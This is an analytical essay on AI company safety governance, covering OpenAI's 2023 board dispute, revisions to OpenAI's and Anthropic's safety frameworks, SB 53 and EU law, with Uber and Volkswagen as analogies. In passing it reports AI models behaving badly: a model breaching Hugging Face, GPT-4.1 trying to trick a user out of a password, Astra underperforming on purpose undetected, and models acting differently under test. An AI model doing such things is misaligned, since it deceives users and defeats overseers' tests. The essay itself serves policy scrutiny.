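Altman returned within days. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took his side and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. More than 750 of them then signed a letter threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The offer made the threat believable, because staff could resign without losing their work or colleagues. Microsoft thereby helped defeat the directors who had objected to not hearing about its unapproved test in India, although its large investment in OpenAI is enough to explain why it stepped in.

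The employees' letter complained about how the directors had dismissed Altman, and the directors had told them little about why. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or the whole executive team would quit. In thezvi's reading of Hagey, the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. If so, protecting her kept them from persuading employees and executives that the dismissal was justified.

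Murati was the first to sign the letter. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The directors eventually told her why they had dismissed him, although thezvi wrote that they had not. In the early hours of Monday 20 November, she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". By then, most of the company had heard three days of speculation.

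Toner testified that Murati was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner blamed her for staying passive when her support could have made the decision legitimate.

Sutskever also signed the letter, and later explained that he had wanted to save the company from destruction. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman. In his deposition, he recalled a meeting at which the executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. Her position is defensible for a director of a charity that exists to make AI safe, but it gave employees little reason to side with the board.

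The directors had also prepared badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed their inexperience. His memo had suggested several people they could talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had. Kwon would have been easy to interview, and he could have been a second senior source for Murati's accusation about GPT-4 Turbo.

Most of the staff who revolted probably hadn't heard about the safety board's part in the dispute, so their revolt doesn't show that they thought the accusations were false. They had to choose between a leader they knew and directors who would not explain themselves, when the company seemed about to break up.

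### What would make a review binding

OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a review, but each episode showed how it could be avoided. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was possible partly because it was unclear which models the rule covered. If a rule requires review of "any significantly more capable model", people can disagree about whether a cheaper version of an old model counts. A company could instead require approval before anyone outside it uses a version whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or tools differ from those of the last approved version. That rule would not need a lawyer's interpretation, and it would also have covered the test in India.

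If every model change required a safety review, a company that changes its models 50 times a year would need 50 reviews, and overworked reviewers might start to approve everything. A quick first check could deal with minor changes, as long as the reviewers, not the product team, decide which changes are minor.

The reviewers also need to keep a written record of the date of each approval and the exact version approved. With such a record, the directors would have seen one approval where Altman reported three. It would also show whether the safety board cleared GPT-4 Turbo before the launch, a question that still depends on one witness's memory after years of litigation.

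A record helps only if the directors see all of it. Suppose a chief executive reports 30 approvals in a year and three are false. A director who checks five at random has about a 43% chance of finding at least one false approval, and checking ten raises the chance to about 72%. If the reviewers send every decision straight to the directors, the chance rises to 100%, and the directors can check without anyone having to accuse the chief executive.

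OpenAI's directors had no such arrangement. One learned about the test in India from an employee after a meeting. Another heard from a member of GPT-4's red team, who had found that an early version would help plan a terrorist attack and urged the director to try the model. Both warnings depended on someone willing to go around the chief executive. A written record would also have helped the directors in November 2023, because they could have shown employees that an approval was missing without revealing that Murati had talked to them.

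The directors' power to dismiss Altman was also a poor way to enforce a review. Using it nearly destroyed the company, so it was hard to threaten over a single unapproved test. A month after Altman's return, OpenAI gave its directors a more practical power, which lets them stop a release without replacing the person who approved it. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that the directors would see the new Safety Advisory Group's reports and could reverse the executives' decisions.

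The new arrangement might not catch another test like the one in India, because the advisory group can't report to the directors on a model that nobody has submitted for review. To notice a missing review, the directors would also need a list of every model in use outside the company to compare with the approvals, and it would have to come from someone other than the executives who launched the models.

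## Changing the safety rules before a release

A company writes its own rules for safety reviews, so it can change them to launch on time instead of skipping a review or ignoring its result. If Heron's maker requires four weeks of testing for biological weapons risks but has time for only two, it can publish a new framework that requires two and launch on 1 June without breaking any rule.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides on both launches and changes to the framework, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Whoever decides on a launch can therefore also change a rule that would delay it. Anthropic separated these powers in version 2 of its policy, under which the board decided on changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

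A safety rule that a company wrote for itself can delay a launch only if changing the rule would cost the company more than following it. Suppose a new framework would cost Heron's maker $10 million in lost trust. The company would follow the old rule if the extra testing cost $5 million, but rewrite it if the testing cost $40 million. Delay costs the most when rivals are close, as in the race models, so the company is most likely to rewrite the rule when safety staff most need it.

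Companies need to be able to change their safety rules, because the early ones were guesses. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required evaluations every three months and a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. After a year, Anthropic concluded that it couldn't measure such a margin with confidence using its existing techniques, and that the short interval led to rushed tests. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. The change was convenient for Anthropic, which had just missed the old deadline by three days, but it also gave testers more time, which safety staff usually want.

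### How to judge a revision

The timing of a rule change is the easiest thing to check, but it can mislead because a change can fall shortly before a launch by chance. A company that launches six models a year, evenly spaced, spends 84 days of the year within two weeks of its next launch. A rule change on a random date has a 23% chance of falling in one of those periods. If the company changes its rules five times on random dates, the chance that at least one change falls in those periods is about 73%. Five changes is realistic, since Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

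Applying the old rule to the new model is more informative than checking when the rule changed. If Heron would have passed under both versions, the change made no difference to this launch. If Heron would have failed or been delayed under the old version, the company needs a good reason for the new one.

A good reason to change a safety rule before a release is usually something the company has learned since it wrote the rule, for example that two weeks of testing find as many faults as four. That would justify the change even if no launch were near. A company that learns from evidence should tighten its rules about as readily as it loosens them. "Our rivals don't do this" is a weaker reason, because it concerns the rule's disadvantage to the company and not the danger the rule is meant to reduce.

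The company should also announce the change before relying on it, show the old wording beside the new, and get approval from someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. An incomplete list of changes can be worse than none, because readers who trust it have no reason to compare the two versions themselves.

### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and launched o3 the next day. The Decoder pointed out that the update came shortly after reports of shortened testing. But OpenAI (2025) had already said in February, in a progress report for the Paris AI summit, that an update was coming. The o3 launch therefore probably did not prompt the whole rewrite, though it may have prompted a late change to one clause.

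OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework tightened some rules and loosened others, so each change needs to be judged separately. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the new version clearly better than the old one, especially in covering misaligned models that the company uses internally, but also underspecified and "totally inadequate".

The best-known change removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. Version 2 tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without saying which it failed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations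 of influence operations.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made a mandatory disinformation test voluntary. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi pointed to the old definition of "Critical" persuasion, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model might persuade a laboratory worker to release a pathogen, which would be severe harm by any definition. OpenAI's argument works better for ordinary persuasion, which is slower, gives other people time to respond and can do good. For example, Fortune cited research in which talking with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

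OpenAI could have taken the milder step of making persuasion a "research category". It created these categories in the same document for dangers that deserve study but don't yet meet the criteria, and moved nuclear and radiological risks into one. Later tests of GPT-4o had reportedly suggested a persuasion rating too high for release. OpenAI partly restored persuasion 13 months later, when it included "harmful manipulation" in the framework it wrote to meet Californian and European law.

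OpenAI also narrowed its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models. It had not done this testing on its newest models, as the Financial Times had just reported. Version 2 says that testing methods should depend on how much access attackers will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release. The company did not plan to release o3's weights. OpenAI's list of 12 key changes mentions "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, but not the narrower commitment.

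One argument for the narrower rule is that an attacker who can't fine-tune a model gains nothing from what a fine-tuned copy could do. Version 2 also calls for a new assessment if OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model. But a thief who steals the weights can fine-tune them too. OpenAI could have argued for the narrower rule openly, and the argument would have been more convincing before the newspaper reported the missing tests.

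### The clause about careless rivals

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. Fortune reported criticism of the line "we may adjust our requirements", which is subject to several conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

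The last condition prevents two companies that both have this clause from repeatedly loosening their safety rules in response to each other. The more careful company could relax its rules to just above the other's level, but the less careful one could not then use the clause to go lower. However, if a single reckless company had no such clause, all the others could still relax their rules to just above its level.

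The effect of relaxing safeguards would depend on whether the same attempts beat both companies' models. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, a rival's block 60%, and attackers try both models. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, about 41% of attackers succeed with at least one model. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards to block 61%, which is still more protective than its rival, about 63% succeed. But if every attempt that beats OpenAI's safeguards also beats the rival's, 40% succeed both before and after the change. The condition on overall risk is therefore the main limit on relaxing safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI using the clause.

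### Anthropic's exception for insiders

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, included a security standard meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning expert employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

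Eight days after loosening its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require ASL-3, but it couldn't rule that out.

For example, the new wording no longer required Anthropic's security to protect against an engineer without government backing who had expert knowledge of the company's systems and decided to copy the weights and sell them.

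Anthropic may not have weakened its actual defences. In October 2024 it described its plans for ASL-3, which included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, simulating insider attacks and running a programme to detect insider threats. These descriptions weren't binding, but they suggest that the company took the problem seriously. It may also have concluded that no company can reliably stop an expert who needs access to do her job, in which case it had promised too much in the old standard.

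But Anthropic had revised the same policy six weeks earlier without changing the insider exclusion. In its log entry for May, the company called the new change "a minor revision" and did not explain what it had learned in between. Without an explanation, the obvious inference is that Anthropic found it could not meet the old standard in time for the launch.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The change of February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

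Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two can differ widely. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse the model. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to attacks.

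Anthropic's reason is that overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused alone, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't rest on new evidence about danger, and Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". A company could use the same reasoning to drop almost any burdensome promise, because there will nearly always be a less careful rival.

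The old rules were also close to applying. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 raised the threshold from a model that could fully automate entry-level research to AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

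However, version 3.0 is stricter about reporting, because the regular Risk Reports it introduced cover all public models, whether or not any of them crosses a threshold. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold. Anthropic therefore gave up a promise about what it would do, but committed to explaining itself more.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. Many also expected it to make some effort from then on, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Events have partly contradicted that prediction. Version 3.1 of the policy, in April, stated explicitly that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November it suspended the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures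 caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But by then OpenAI's leaders were also calling for limits, so a pause was less likely to leave Anthropic isolated, and the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

Version 3.0 replaced some of the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met at least one goal almost three months early, in October 2026, when it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. But that goal didn't require Anthropic to delay a product, so meeting it is weak evidence that the company would keep a goal that did. Anthropic plans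 to produce a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and that may be a harder test.

Anthropic's version 3.0 also has a clause about rivals, but it works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. OpenAI starts with strict safeguards and may relax them once it has confirmed that a rival is careless. Anthropic has no initial duty to follow the industry recommendations, but it commits to staying in line with them when it can be confident that relevant rivals are doing the same. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is common. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards as they are, while Anthropic's additional commitments don't apply.

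### Writing the rule while the model waits

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached a Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had not finished rewriting the framework when the model officially crossed the threshold. On 28 September, after the launch, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for the new practices as work in progress.

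The old rule did have some effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow its work on Astra. But version 2 doesn't specify which safeguards would meet the "Critical standard" that lets development resume, so OpenAI had to decide that while Astra was waiting for release. OpenAI later reported that when it tested attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 2 contains no pass mark to compare that result with.

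OpenAI nevertheless had good reasons to rewrite its rules. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is direct evidence that the old practices were inadequate, and the new ones are stricter and more expensive. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company was rewriting its rules at the time and could have lowered the bar instead.

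### Which changes pass

| Change | Reason the company gave | Did it loosen a rule that was about to apply? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: longer interval between tests | Short deadlines led to rushed tests | Yes, but it gave testers more time | Passes |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion no longer tracked | Persuasion did not fit the new criteria | Possibly | Passes on openness, fails on its reason |
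| OpenAI, April 2025: less testing of fine-tuned versions | Tests should match attackers' access | Yes, a day before o3 | Fails, mainly on openness |
| OpenAI, April 2025: rival clause | A careless rival can raise the overall risk | No | Passes, if OpenAI keeps to the conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded | None in the log entry | Yes, eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Fails |
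| Anthropic, February 2026: promise to pause dropped | A pause by one company may not reduce risk | Partly | Passes on openness, fails on its reason |
| OpenAI, August 2026: stricter safeguards for training | A real incident and Astra's test results | No | Passes so far, though the standard came late |

In all of these cases, the companies' rules show who had the power to make the change, but the public documents don't show what the safety staff advised. If OpenAI published the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation with each new version of its safety rules, outsiders could tell whether leadership had followed the group's advice.

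A company could remove much of the suspicion by applying any change that loosens its framework only to models that it starts testing after announcing the change. If Heron's maker discovered in May that two weeks of testing were enough, it could use the shorter period for its next model, but would still test Heron for four weeks. The company would sometimes waste two weeks on a rule that it knew was mistaken, but no executive could save a launch date by rewriting the framework, and staff could trust that the rules would not loosen during testing. The company would also have to prevent the chief executive from changing this restriction alone, for example by requiring the board's consent to any exception.

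## Avoiding tests and reports that the law requires

When OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety rules in 2025, they risked little more than criticism. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. European Union law also requires evaluations of the most capable models, regardless of what a company has promised in its framework. A company can therefore break the law by skipping a test or a report, but whether it has done so often depends on the meaning of a word such as "frontier" or "deploy".

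### Reports that companies had only promised

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and several other developers promised the White House that they would publish a safety report with each significant new model. The promise covered only models more powerful than any already released, and no law required the companies to keep it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to paying subscribers and developers on 25 March 2025, and to free users within days. It published no model card, Google's name for a system card, at launch. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after launch and two months before general availability. Outside experts complained that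 it had too little detail to be of much use.

Doshi's explanation is less convincing because Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available and had no model card. Google also decides when a model stops being experimental, so it could delay a report for months while millions of people use the model. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a similar promise it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

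OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". That was a reasonable description of its abilities, since stronger models were already on the market. Whether OpenAI kept its 2023 promise depends on whether the companies meant the frontier at the time of the promise or at the time of release. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when it made the promise.

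However, a weaker model can have safety faults that a stronger one lacks. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that GPT-4.1 misbehaved more often than GPT-4o after both were fine-tuned on insecure code. For example, GPT-4.1 tried to trick a user into revealing a password. OpenAI's argument is therefore a better reason for a shorter report than for no report. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it put the model's scores on a new public page of safety results.

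Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching without a report, but they worked for its competitors and could not have delayed the launch.

### What California requires

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

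A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

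SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test. A company's framework must describe how it sets thresholds and assesses models against them, but the company chooses the thresholds and the assessments. Ziosi and colleagues explain that early rules may lock in bad policy because AI changes so quickly, while waiting may leave people unprotected, so the law first collects evidence that legislators can use to write later rules.

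The company can also change its framework. It must publish any important change with a justification, but it has 30 days to do so. Heron's maker could apparently loosen a rule on 31 May, launch on 1 June and explain the change at the end of June.

SB 53 would still have made the explanations Google and OpenAI gave in 2025 harder to use. The law has no general exemption for experimental releases. Giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, but Google would have struggled to describe a release to the general public that way. Whether OpenAI had to report on GPT-4.1 would have depended on how much computing power it used to train the model, which it hasn't disclosed, and not on how the model compared with its rivals.

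Gaps in California's SB 53 let a company leave some incidents unreported without breaking the law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The state said that when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, the incident fell below this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed. After the breach, it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

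### What Europe, New York and Washington require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

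The Act sets no pass mark and leaves companies a lot of freedom in choosing methods. But a company that deletes a test from its own framework still has a duty to evaluate, which may not be true in California.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose large fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement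 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will take effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text is close to SB 53, and both laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks but do not prescribe tests. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main differences in reporting and rulemaking are that New York gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident and lets the state's Department of Financial Services write further regulations. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

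In early December 2026, no federal rule required developers to test a model for safety before releasing it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal role in testing, but only in a set of principles for future legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

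| Rule | In force | Who must comply | Does it require testing? | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Only what the company's framework promises | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| AI Act (EU) | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, including adversarial testing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
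| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Only what the company's framework promises | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for required filings |
| Executive order (US) | June 2026 | Developers who volunteer | No | None | None |

The difference between Californian and EU penalties is large enough to change a company's decision. In the earlier example, an extra week of testing cost Heron's maker $20 million and saved it an expected $10 million, so it launched. If skipping the week also meant a certain $1 million fine under SB 53, testing would save $11 million and the company would still launch. Californian fines alone would change the decision only if the state proved more than ten violations and won the maximum fine for each. If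 the company's worldwide turnover is $10 billion, the EU can fine it up to $300 million, and a greater than 1 in 30 chance of paying that fine would make it wait.

This calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, which may matter more than the fine in California. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules would also help anyone who later sues it over harm from the same model.

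### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a safeguard rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Altman said it was the first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had launched it without safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deception, sabotage of safety research or hiding its abilities.

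OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

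The company's interpretation makes some sense. A model that can break into a computer but soon loses track of its plan is less likely to escape control than one that can work alone for days. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the rule would still apply to a more autonomous model with high cyber capability.

The evidence about this model is less persuasive. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and weak results on proxy tests can't show that a model lacks an ability. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

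Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Even if he is wrong, OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the launch, since SB 53 allows a company to change its framework. Instead, on launch day, it announced the interpretation it needed.

An honest mistake might not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no matching exception for failing to follow a framework. If a court preferred the Midas Project's interpretation, OpenAI might avoid a penalty for saying it had complied but still face one for the missing safeguards. Good faith could still reduce any penalty, because its size depends on the severity of the violation.

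### The missing risk tiers

The second dispute concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model is supposed to get a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tiers determine which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

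OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project alleged that the company had violated SB 53 at least three times during the year, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, stressed that the law requires little, since companies choose the rules they have to follow.

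This allegation is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can compare the framework with the system cards. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke a commitment in its framework. If it assigned them and kept them private, its launch reports left out results that SB 53 requires it to summarise. The law lets companies withhold details to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they remove.

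OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its existing practices met particular legal requirements. OpenAI did publish evaluations of the models under that framework.

That answer works fairly well for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the highest level in the older framework, so a reader can guess that it belongs in a high tier. It doesn't work for loss of control, which the older framework doesn't assess as a separate category, according to the Midas Project. The older framework probably doesn't assess harmful manipulation either, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under it in 2025.

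OpenAI did study some behaviour relevant to loss of control, such as Astra's ability to underperform on purpose. But without a tier for Astra, outsiders can't tell which of the promised safeguards it should have had, or whether OpenAI applied them.

The June preview may be easier to defend than the other two releases. If OpenAI gave it to outsiders mainly for evaluation, the release would not count as deployment and would not have needed a public report. OpenAI cannot use that defence for GPT-5.6 or Astra, which it sold as finished products.

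The three releases lacked 12 tiers in total. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier as one. The EU could impose a far larger penalty, but outsiders know less about OpenAI's position there. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, which uses the same four categories. Companies that follow the code send the AI Office a confidential report on each model, so OpenAI may have given the regulator tiers that the public hasn't seen.

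### Uber's self-driving cars in San Francisco

A company that doesn't comply with a legal duty may be openly refusing, may honestly believe the duty doesn't apply, may be using a convenient interpretation to avoid it, or may be hiding facts that would reveal a breach. An honest interpretation and a convenient one are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the company claims that its product falls outside the rule. Uber made such a claim, and a regulator resolved the case within a week.

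On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a state testing permit. The permit cost $150, and 20 other companies had one. Permit holders had to report crashes and the times a human driver had to take over, which gave the public information about how well the cars worked.

California defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, argued that Uber's cars needed a person to monitor them, so they were not autonomous. He compared them to cars with advanced driver assistance, which anyone could drive without a special permit.

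Uber's interpretation matched the wording of the definition but would have made the permit system pointless. California's testing rules required a trained driver to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and be ready to take over. If having such a driver meant that a car wasn't autonomous, every company that followed the testing rules would have been exempt from them. An interpretation that exempts everyone from a rule is probably wrong, and a company with good lawyers is likely to know that.

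On the first day, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told Uber to stop. Uber kept driving, and the attorney general threatened to take it to court. Uber had begun by scoping out, but continuing after the regulator rejected its interpretation of the law came close to open refusal. On 21 December, the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its trial to Arizona. Uber obtained a Californian permit the following March, and no court ever ruled on its interpretation.

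Uber was open about its view of the permit rule but less reliable about what its cars did. When one ran a red light on the first day, Uber blamed the human driver. The New York Times later reported, citing employees and internal documents, that the car had been driving itself.

The department could act quickly because it could see the cars on the street and cancel their registrations. SB 53 gives California officials no comparable power over AI models. They can ask a court for a penalty after a violation, but the law doesn't let them block a release while they dispute the meaning of a word with the company.

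### Volkswagen's hidden software

The clearest case of concealment is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University measured the difference on the road and reported it in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted the truth in September 2015 after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to crimes including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

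Volkswagen took the test and made the result meaningless, rather than arguing that the test didn't apply to its cars. This is harder to detect than a missing report because the paperwork looks complete.

An AI model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, but that alone doesn't mean its developer cheated as Volkswagen did. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to do this, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. The developer would be concealing the problem if it knew that a test result was misleading and published it as evidence of safety. SB 53 would then treat the publication as a false or misleading statement, provided the error was important enough. By contrast, OpenAI disclosed that Astra could underperform without detection, which warns readers not to rely too heavily on the test results.

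### How the AI cases compare

Google's "experimental" label in 2025 is the closest of the AI cases to Uber's argument. If a company can release a model to the whole public and still postpone the report, it can postpone every report the same way. But Google broke no law, and it published the model card earlier than it had said it would. Under OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1, the promise to publish reports still applied to stronger models, and that description is easier to accept as an honest interpretation.

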